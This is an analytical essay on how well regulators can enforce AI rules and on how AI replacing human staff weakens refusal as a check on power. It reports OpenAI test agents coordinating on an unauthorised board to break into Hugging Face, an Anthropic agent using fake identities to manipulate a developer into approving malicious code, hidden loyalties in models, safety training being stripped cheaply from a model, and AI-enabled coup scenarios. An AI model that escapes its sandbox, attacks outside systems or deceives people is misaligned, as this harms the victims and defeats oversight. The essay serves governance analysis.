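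## The staff, money and time that enforcement takes

Customers and employees can put pressure on a company only while they care about the issue. A public agency can pursue the same company for a decade, but it needs legal powers, staff and money, and the company usually has far more staff and money.

### What an enforcer needs

An enforcer needs the power to demand documents and answers, since most of the evidence against an AI company is on the company's own computers. It also needs engineers who can judge whether the answers are true, and computing power to test models and search records. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents in July used roughly $400,000 worth of AI, which OpenAI gave them free, but a regulator that wanted to avoid such favours would have to pay for it.

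The enforcer also needs lawyers and enough money to keep them on a case through every appeal. It has to act while the conduct still matters, and its sanctions have to be larger for larger firms. The people it investigates should not be able to dismiss its leaders or cut its budget.

The EU's AI Office, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's AI Security Institute each lack some of the staff, money or time that enforcement takes. The AI Office figures come from *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

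| | EU AI Office | US FTC | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance | About 1,100 planned for 2026, to cover almost every industry | More than 100 technical staff |
| Can it demand information? | Yes | Yes | No, companies cooperate voluntarily |
| Can it fine? | Up to 3 per cent of turnover for developers of general-purpose models | Mostly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule | No |
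| Whom it answers to | The European Commission | The president, increasingly | A government department |

Fewer than 40 people at the AI Office check the most capable models, though the number depends on who is counted. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the evaluation unit. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, says the job will probably take more than 150 people and blames slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay scales. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in 2027, which would bring the safety team to 76 people if it got all of them.

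The Trump administration asked Congress to give the FTC $383.6 million for 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025, more than 200 times as much. The UK institute is better funded for its size. The government's November 2026 Budget included £120 million for it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. An enforcer doesn't have to match a developer's spending, because testing a model costs much less than building one. But it has to hire from the same few thousand people as developers, who can offer them shares.

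Enforcers also have limited independence. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, despite a 1935 Supreme Court precedent that protected commissioners from such dismissals. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington.

Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the Commission, complains that enforcement is often split among many small agencies with narrow tasks, while companies move easily across borders. Veitch (2025) quotes him in *Algorithmic A-Legality* and goes further, arguing that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law altogether because software does not respond to sanctions. But the software's developers can still be sanctioned, since they have money and offices. The more immediate problem is whether anyone has the staff to pursue them.

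### What delay does to a fine

Becker's condition for deterrence multiplies the chance of a sanction by its size. A firm also cares when it has to pay, because money it keeps for longer can earn a return. If p is the chance of a sanction, f the fine, t the delay in years and r the yearly return the firm expects on its money (the discount rate), the expected penalty today is

p × f / (1 + r)^t.

Take a developer with a worldwide turnover of €60 billion. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent is €1.8 billion. With a 20 per cent chance of a sanction, a delay of four years and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the expected penalty is

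0.2 × €1.8 billion / 1.1⁴ = €246 million,

or about a day and a half of the firm's sales. Changing one term at a time gives these results:

| Change | Expected penalty today |
|---|---|
| None | €246 million |
| Chance of a sanction rises to 40 per cent | €492 million |
| Chance falls to 10 per cent | €123 million |
| Firm pays after one year | €327 million |
| Firm pays after ten years | €139 million |
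| Discount rate of 5 per cent | €296 million |
| Discount rate of 20 per cent | €174 million |
| Fine of 1 per cent of turnover instead of 3 | €82 million |

Doubling the chance of a sanction doubles the expected penalty, whereas abolishing the delay would raise it by only 46 per cent, so hiring investigators seems to increase the penalty more than speeding up cases does. Speed matters more than the table suggests, though, because the firm goes on profiting from the breach until the case ends. If the breach earns the same amount every year and the case takes four years, the breach pays as long as it earns more than about €78 million a year. If the case takes one year, the breach has to earn more than €360 million. An early order to stop can therefore be worth more than a large fine later.

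The 20 per cent is only an assumption. Nobody knows the real chance for an AI developer, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

### Facebook's $5 billion

In 2012 Facebook settled a case with the FTC by promising not to mislead users about who could see their data. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. The FTC found that Facebook had broken its promise, and in July 2019 it announced a penalty of $5 billion. The agency said this was almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any country had imposed before.

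The $5 billion penalty was about 9 per cent of Facebook's revenue in 2018, or nearly three months' profit. When reporters learned on 12 July that the commissioners had approved the deal, Facebook's shares rose by almost 2 per cent, adding about $10 billion to the company's value. The rise suggests that investors had feared something worse, such as limits on how Facebook could use personal data for advertising. It doesn't show that the penalty cost Facebook nothing, because investors already expected one of about this size. Facebook had told them in April that it might pay between $3 billion and $5 billion.

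The settlement's one narrow limit of this kind barred Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if it had obtained them for a security feature, such as two-factor authentication. It also required a privacy committee on the board and made Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, certify every quarter that the company was complying. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the company's business model unchanged and protected its executives. The majority replied that a court would probably have given them less after years of litigation.

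The FTC had reason to worry about a long fight, because in 2019 it had about 40 people working full time on privacy for the whole American economy. A small agency can still win a very large sum in sixteen months if the company wants to settle, but the company then has a lot of influence over the other terms of the settlement.

### Ireland's unpaid fines

Under the EU's data-protection law, the country where a company has its European headquarters usually leads the case against it. For Meta, Google, TikTok and many others, that country is Ireland. From 2020 to the start of 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed a little over €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent.

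Most of that money may still be collected. Irish law bars the commission from collecting a fine until a court has confirmed it, and companies can appeal, which takes years. The commission fined WhatsApp, which Meta owns, €225 million in September 2021, and WhatsApp was still fighting the fine in court in 2026. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, paying a fine five years late makes it 38 per cent cheaper.

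The investigations are slow too. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where the NSA could read it. The commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for such transfers in May 2023, almost ten years later, and ordered it to stop them. Before the deadline, the EU and the United States made a new agreement that allowed the transfers.

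Money explains only part of this. The commission had about 30 staff in 2014 and has more than 250 now. Ireland also gains jobs and taxes from the companies it regulates, and other European regulators have repeatedly found the commission's proposed penalties too low. They forced it to raise a fine on WhatsApp from between €30 million and €50 million to €225 million, and one on Facebook, in a case about advertising, from at most €36 million to €210 million. Even so, the commission has imposed larger fines than any other data-protection authority in Europe.

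For AI, the EU avoided part of the Irish problem by having the Commission enforce the rules on general-purpose models, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Developers can still appeal the Commission's decisions.

### Europe's powers over AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. National authorities enforce the Act against most other AI systems, but the EU has postponed the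 Act's rules for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028.

The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though they reportedly included some of the leading developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The Commission can fine companies for false or misleading answers, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

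*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. The Commission has not announced a fine under its powers over models, which is unsurprising after four months. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thinks companies have more to fear from an order to stop using a system until they can show it complies.

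More staff would not solve every problem. The EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times therefore called the breach a murky area for enforcement. The exemption leaves a large gap, because some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened inside developers' own tests.

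People who want strong enforcement also disagree about where to assign staff. Touzet would concentrate them on the few developers with the most capable models. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in Dagens PS against devoting all resources to cybersecurity and loss of control, because priorities should not follow the headlines. Both have a point, but Touzet's choice seems better for an AI Office with fewer than 40 people, since national authorities can handle many of the more ordinary harms and nobody else in Europe can inspect a frontier model. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, 2026).

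Pressure from Washington may affect enforcement more than staffing does. Soares reports that in July the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaign groups still urged the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve". If the Commission fears tariffs on European cars, it could send another letter instead, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that fear from ordinary caution.

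### Incidents that California never hears about

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
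- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Under this law, a developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody got hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and, as Goyal and colleagues noted, did not trigger the rule.

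The legislature kept the definition narrow because a small state office that received a report of every odd thing a model did would have thousands to read and would miss the serious ones. But aviation regulators collect reports of near misses, because near misses are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. California could ask for short, confidential reports of stolen weights and of models that break into outside systems, even when no one has been injured.

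The 15-day deadline also depends on discovery, so it may never start if a developer has poor monitoring. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI, whose annual revenue is above $40 billion, takes in $1 million in about a quarter of an hour.

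### Paying informants and letting victims sue

An agency short of investigators can get help from people who already know the facts. The AI Office has a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report a developer and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The office offers no reward for reports. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation but doesn't pay them for reporting either.

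The US Securities and Exchange Commission does pay informants, who receive between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects when their tips lead to penalties above $1 million. Since 2011 it has paid out more than $2 billion, including nearly $279 million to one person in 2023. Ten per cent of the €1.8 billion fine in the earlier example would be €180 million, enough to interest even an engineer with valuable shares in her employer. Rewards raise the chance of a sanction, and most of the possible gain in deterrence comes from raising that chance.

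The main objection to rewarding whistleblowers is that an agency needs staff to read their tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in 2024, more than half of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. An employee might also keep quiet while a breach grows, hoping for a larger reward later, although an agency can reduce the reward if the employee delays. Rewards would work best for an agency that already had enough staff to follow up the good tips.

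Private lawsuits bring in lawyers whom the state doesn't have to pay. Illinois and Texas provide a rough comparison, because both restrict how companies may collect face scans and fingerprints. Illinois lets people sue, and Facebook agreed to pay them $650 million in a settlement that a judge approved in 2021. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, and no attorney general used the law until 2022, 13 years after it took effect. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, paid $1.4 billion to settle that case.

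Critics of private suits fear enormous claims over harmless violations. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints to see their payslips, estimated in 2023 that it could owe more than $17 billion under the Illinois law. The legislature reduced the possible damages the next year. Capping damages per person from the start would have largely answered this objection.

The EU is moving cautiously in this direction. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and individuals can enforce the ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Individuals have much less say over frontier models, because the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that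 build products on these models can complain through a separate channel, but may not want to quarrel with their supplier.

### Levies and market bans

A levy makes regulated companies pay for their own supervision. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for the cost of enforcing the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. A levy of 0.05 per cent of turnover would raise €30 million a year from a developer with a turnover of €60 billion, enough for 150 staff at €200,000 each. The AI Office would still need permission to pay such salaries.

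An agency that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to shrink the company. Legislators can limit this risk by fixing the rate in law and having the money collected centrally, so that no firm can threaten to withhold its share. Companies will also contest the fees. In September 2025 Meta and TikTok persuaded an EU court that the Commission had set out its method for calculating the platform fee in the wrong kind of legal act, and the Commission had to reissue the method in the correct form.

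Excluding a company from a market takes less money than fining it and can work much faster. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had added an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data, all changes that cost it little. The authority took until December 2024 to fine OpenAI €15 million.

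A ban also hurts everyone who uses the product, which makes it hard to sustain once hospitals and ministries depend on a model. In a small country, the developer may simply leave. And a ban can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Registering models

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, thinks governments first need to know which models exist. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains the national register of frontier models that she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. A developer would tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, how it had tested the model, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential. A model would not have to pass any test to be registered, but a developer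 that lied or left things out would face penalties.

Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. Thousands of companies would then help enforce the rule at little public cost, and foreign developers would have to register too, because they couldn't sell to anyone otherwise. The government could also cut off models already in use. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could suspend the registrations of similar models, and customers' software could check a model's status each time it sent a request.

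Hadfield would also register AI agents that make contracts or run businesses, so that a person whom an agent cheats knows whom to sue.

The off switch works through buyers, so it has no effect on a model that nobody has bought yet. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for internal use should have to check the register. A developer's use of its own unreleased models raises the same difficulty, with higher stakes.

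A government could also abuse the power to suspend models. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had to rely on procurement laws. A president who controlled the register could have threatened to suspend Claude for every commercial customer in the country. A safer version would let officials suspend a model for a few days in an emergency, then require them to justify it to a judge.

### Licensed private regulators

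Hadfield also has a more radical answer to the shortage of staff. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government decide what regulation should achieve and license several private companies to work out how. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these companies and follow its rules. Her co-author, Jack Clark, is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

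In the paper's example, a government wants to reduce the risk that a model helps terrorists make biological weapons. It announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group licenses companies whose methods give high confidence that a model doesn't help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The testing companies compete on price and convenience, and investors fund them because the law guarantees customers. The expert group keeps checking their work and can suspend a licence. A company that tests well could sell its services in many countries, each with its own licensing standard, so governments would not have to agree on one set of rules.

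This would pay for many more testers, at private-sector salaries. But the developer would choose and pay its regulator, an arrangement that failed with pollution auditors in Gujarat and with credit ratings. Hadfield replies that a private regulator loses its whole business if the government withdraws its licence, and that public regulators are also tempted by campaign money and the hope of a later job in the industry. She concludes that industry would probably capture private regulators no more often than public ones, and perhaps less often.

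Her reply works only if the government can see bad results. It can count accidents involving self-driving cars and compare one private regulator's customers with another's. Catastrophes are too rare to compare in this way. A regulator so lax that its customers had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year would still have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years (0.99¹⁰). The expert group would have to judge the methods themselves, which takes much of the expertise that governments lack.

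The threat to withdraw a licence also has to be believable. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms were left. In 2005 American prosecutors had strong evidence that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters. They settled for $456 million instead of indicting it, partly because they did not want to reduce the number to three. Hadfield and Clark see this danger and suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market.

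Governments could also follow Gujarat in assigning each developer a licensed regulator at random and having a second one repeat some of its tests without warning. Random assignment would weaken the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark want, since a regulator could no longer win business by being cheaper. Regulators could still compete for licences by finding more faults than their rivals.

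## What changes when AI does the work of soldiers, officials and employees

Courts, auditors and boycotters all rely on insiders at governments and companies who can refuse an order, resign or report what they know. Such people have sometimes stopped their employers. A paralegal copied the tobacco industry's papers, for example, and two senior Justice Department officials resigned rather than dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. If AI does these people's work, their employers no longer need their consent.

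### Why power has needed cooperation

Rose Hadshar studies this problem at Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said that anyone who wants to run Amazon, invade a country or launch a coup today needs a great many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be. She expects AI to remove that limit. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A leader with an AI workforce would not have to convince so many people that the work was at least acceptable.

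In August 1991 Communist hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned to storm the Russian parliament, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army sent his troops in under another commander and later jailed Xu.

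According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a government has to avoid antagonising its security forces, or doing too much harm to the population they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Autonomous weapons would weaken this restraint. AI surveillance would also help a government predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on it.

Workers also have economic power. Hadshar points out that a government can lock people up but can't confiscate their ability to work. Governments look after their citizens partly because healthy, educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, a government would have less reason to do so, as in some oil-rich autocracies. Strikes would also lose their power. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 because the company could not operate without them.

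### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 people to carry it out, and each independently refuses with a probability of 2 per cent. The chance that all of them comply is

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13 per cent.

If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance is

0.98⁵ = 90 per cent.

The individuals are just as likely to refuse as before, but there are fewer of them.

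In reality, people don't decide independently whether to refuse orders. Soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and they tend to be shocked by the same orders. A leader can also replace people who refuse. The table shows how much these factors matter, with the average refusal rate held at 2 per cent in every row.

| How people refuse | All comply, 100 needed | All comply, 5 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 13% | 90% |
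| Half of orders meet no refusals; for the other half, each person refuses with a probability of 4 per cent | 51% | 91% |
| Everyone refuses together or nobody does | 98% | 98% |
| Independently, but the leader can replace each refuser once | 96% | 99.8% |

A large staff offers much less protection than the simple calculation suggests if people tend to think alike or are easy to replace. But a refusal can also warn outsiders. With 100 people deciding independently, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one refuses, and that person may tell a journalist or a judge. With five people, the chance is 10 per cent, and probably lower still, because a leader who keeps only five people will keep the most loyal.

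A court ruling would also constrain a government much less if automation reduced the number of people needed to carry out an order. In the coordination model, a public ruling makes people more willing to refuse. Suppose it raises each person's chance of refusing from 2 to 10 per cent. If the order needs 100 people, the chance that all comply falls from 13 per cent to almost zero. If it needs five, the chance falls only from 90 to 59 per cent.

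### How an AI-enabled coup might work

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could seize power. A head of state could deploy military AI that obeys him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could train hidden loyalties into a model, which could pass them on to later models it helps build, including ones used by ministries and armies. Or a few people could have exclusive use of a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and hacking.

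*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased models, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next system. Outsiders might not know the system exists.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. But in some past coups a few battalions were enough, because the plotters persuaded the rest of the army to stay out. A plotter with AI might therefore need to automate only a small part of the armed forces, but would still have to be confident that the human soldiers would not fight back.

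Hadshar also describes a slower route without a coup. Elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies. Most people have no job, so they vote for whoever promises the largest payments from the state, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. In this scenario nobody receives a plainly unlawful order, so officials have no obvious order to refuse and plaintiffs have little to challenge in court.

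Australia replaced officials with software much simpler than advanced AI in a scheme called Robodebt. Welfare staff used to check by hand when tax records suggested that someone had been overpaid. From 2016 a program spread the person's yearly income evenly over the year and demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment. This misstated the income of anyone whose earnings varied, and the responsible department had received legal advice in 2014 that the method was unlawful. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and the scheme pursued more than 400,000 people.

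Some staff objected, but the program could keep sending letters without their agreement. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that one woman's debt was unlawful, and the courts later approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion. A lawsuit eventually constrained the government, but only after three years, during which the software did work that a large staff of caseworkers would have done more slowly and probably with more objections.

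### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their case that a better model changes society only after a long chain of events, in which companies turn it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. They think AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, so institutions have many chances to intervene.

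They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities advance quickly, because a better model can't by itself reorganise a ministry or change a law. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the last century although everyone can see the drawbacks. For the same reason, they don't think AI that improves itself would lead to superintelligence. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite an early estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

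Armies and ministries are among the slowest organisations to adopt new technology. The Pentagon was eager to use Claude but still spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a clearance. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI adoption is slow, courts and legislators have years to notice and respond to each step.

AI also depends on people outside the organisation that uses it. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. Large data centres can need as much electricity as a city, and AI companies need money from customers and investors. An executive who tried to seize power with his company's models would give these suppliers, customers and investors a reason to stop dealing with him.

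This dependence limits companies more than governments, since a government can order the local power company to keep supplying it. It also works slowly, whereas the Moscow coup was over in three days. Installed chips will run for years, so a supplier who stopped deliveries could prevent a regime from expanding its AI but not from using what it had.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for the economy as a whole, where millions of organisations have to decide to change. It is weaker for a government that wants to get rid of its own officials. Much of the delay they describe comes from careful or reluctant institutions, but here the head of the institution would be pushing for the change. Australia went from a proposal to a fully automated debt scheme in about two years. Whoever deploys the AI also has most of the chances to intervene, and in this case that is the actor that needs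 constraining.

They also argue that people can keep AI under control without first making sure that its goals match ours, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. Such control would help protect against AI that acts against its owner, but an owner who wants to misuse AI also needs it. 80,000 Hours notes that people may hesitate to use AI to seek power if they fear that it will turn on them, and better control would remove that fear.

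Hadshar concedes that if AI stopped improving at its December 2025 level, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Experts disagree widely about how soon AI could do everything people do. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about all occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116.

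### What agents did without help in 2026

During the break-in at Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and no human took part. AI agents can therefore already carry out some large joint operations without human accomplices, at least against computers.

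Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports a case from the UK's AI Security Institute. In an unusually permissive test of hacking skills, an Anthropic agent created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. No known harm resulted. The agent still needed a person's approval. As AI takes over more work, the people who remain may have to refuse requests that seem to come from colleagues they trust.

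Both cases also support the view that AI is hard to use for a coup. The agents did things their developers had not asked for, and a plotter could hardly rely on a secret army that might attack the wrong target. The Berkman Klein Center's *towards science ai agent reliability* (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy.

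Unreliable AI agents can frustrate a plan much as disobedient people can. If an operation has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it will complete all 100 without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time. But errors are easier to overcome than refusals. The plotter can have a second agent find and fix mistakes, and AI companies are spending heavily to make errors rarer because their honest customers also want reliable agents.

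Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the AI community was nowhere near building AI that improves itself. That claim looks less secure now that METR has found that Anthropic's AI development is speeding up, and Axios reports that laboratories and investors are increasingly organising around the possibility of self-improvement. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how fast a ministry will replace its staff, and we can't infer that from either report. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts their points about reliability and slow adoption but argues that they understate AI's impact.

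The evidence does not show that anyone could run a state or a large company without people today. But replacing even some of them with AI weakens the constraint they provide. If each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing an order, reducing the number of people from 100 to 50 raises the chance that all comply from 13 to 36 per cent.

### Training machines to refuse

If AI replaces people who might have refused unlawful orders, developers could train it to refuse them too. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, proposes agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws. The law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. The paper uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that obey their owner even when he tells them to break the law. Fear of prison or a conscience may restrain a human henchman,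 but software has neither restraint unless someone builds one in. The paper considers refusal especially important in government, where immunity and pardons often protect the people who give the orders.

Copies of one AI model tend to behave alike, so they tend to refuse an order together or not at all. This could make AI a much stronger check than human staff. If a judge ruled a policy unlawful and every copy followed the ruling, the whole automated department would stop on the same day, which no group of officials could coordinate. But if someone trained the model to obey orders even when they are unlawful, every copy would keep carrying out the policy.

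A machine's refusal is also easier to get around than a person's. Suppose a model refuses an unlawful order 98 per cent of the time, and its operator can give the order to a fresh copy as often as he likes. If the attempts are independent, 50 of them give him a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A soldier would remember the first 49 requests and might report them, but a fresh copy has no memory of them and can't, unless the system keeps a log that somebody else reads.

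Whoever holds a model's weights has the most control over it, because they can retrain it. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's openly available models for less than $200. A law that required military AI to refuse unlawful orders would therefore need inspectors to check the version in use. They could calculate a hash, a short number derived from the weights, for the model they had tested and compare it with the hash of the model on the army's computers. The two would almost certainly differ if anyone had changed the weights. But the inspectors would need access to those computers, which the government controls. A model with a hidden loyalty could also pass the original test.

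Someone then has to decide which orders are lawful. A model that refused only unlawful orders should in theory have satisfied the Pentagon, which wanted Claude for all lawful uses. In practice, the government's lawyers can nearly always argue that an order is lawful, as they did about the flights to El Salvador. A model that accepted their opinion would refuse almost nothing, and its compliance would make unlawful orders look legal. Waiting for a court ruling would take too long in a coup. O'Keefe's proposal would probably work best for acts that are unlawful on almost any reading of the law, such as firing on a parliament or cancelling an election.

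Some valuable refusals have nothing to do with law. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he could not be sure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI in charge of dangerous weapons could permit this kind of disobedience. It suggests that countries might do best to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control of their armed forces. Each side would benefit if the other side's officers could still doubt a computer. Checking that they had done so would be hard, because a human who approves every recommendation within seconds looks much the same from outside as one who thinks about it.

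### Cheaper lawsuits

Tobacco companies won against smokers for decades by making them run out of money, and better legal tools should help people who can't afford lawyers. But Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, doubt that cheaper legal work will lead to cheaper results. The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on whether one side's lawyers are better than the other's, so if both sides can produce ten times as many motions, both may have to do so to keep up.

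Suppose a plaintiff has $1 million to spend against a company that can force her to do $5 million worth of legal work. She runs out of money and settles. If AI cuts the cost of each task by 90 per cent, the same work costs her $500,000 and she can go on to trial. If the company responds by creating ten times as much work, her costs rise to $5 million again. Judges can stop this by limiting the length and number of filings, or by appointing a neutral expert to manage the exchange of documents, which Curl and colleagues recommend.

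Verifying AI's work is less of a problem in litigation than in military use, because opposing lawyers have good reason to look for mistakes. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The other side could not find the cases, and the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Technology has sometimes helped the stronger party more. Cheaper filing allowed American debt collectors to sue on a huge scale, and Curl and colleagues report that the collectors' lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70 per cent of the defendants lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. An AI tool could easily help them fill in the response form, but rules against practising law without a licence make it risky to provide one. When the non-profit Upsolve wanted to train human volunteers to help New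 Yorkers with such forms, it had to go to court. It won protection at first, but lost it when the state appealed.

Even if both sides gain equally, the courts may not cope with the extra cases. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor whom the paper cites, predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation roughly two- to fivefold. He calculates that giving the federal courts all the money now spent on civil legal aid would raise their capacity by at most 30 per cent. Longer queues usually favour the defendant, which is the stronger party in a suit against a large AI company. Legislators could avoid much of this delay by appointing more judges, though Arbel doubts that American politics would allow it.

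### Searching the records

A defence lawyers' association estimates that parties to a lawsuit hand over more than a thousand pages for every page that appears at trial. Software that can read every page makes it much harder to hide a damaging document among the rest. A small team would now need only days to search the 30 million pages that Minnesota obtained from the tobacco industry.

Such software makes mistakes, but people can check it with little effort. Suppose a search through a million documents finds 8,000 of the 10,000 that matter and leaves the other 2,000 among about 990,000 rejects. A lawyer who reads 1,500 rejects at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one important document that the search missed. METR's investigators found errors of this kind in the analysis that an OpenAI model did for them.

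Automated review helps enforcers a great deal once they have the records, but hardly at all before that. The party that holds the records usually runs the first search, decides which documents are confidential and knows what it has deleted. No software can find a log that the company never kept or handed over. Automated review would help more if the law also required complete logs of what AI agents do.

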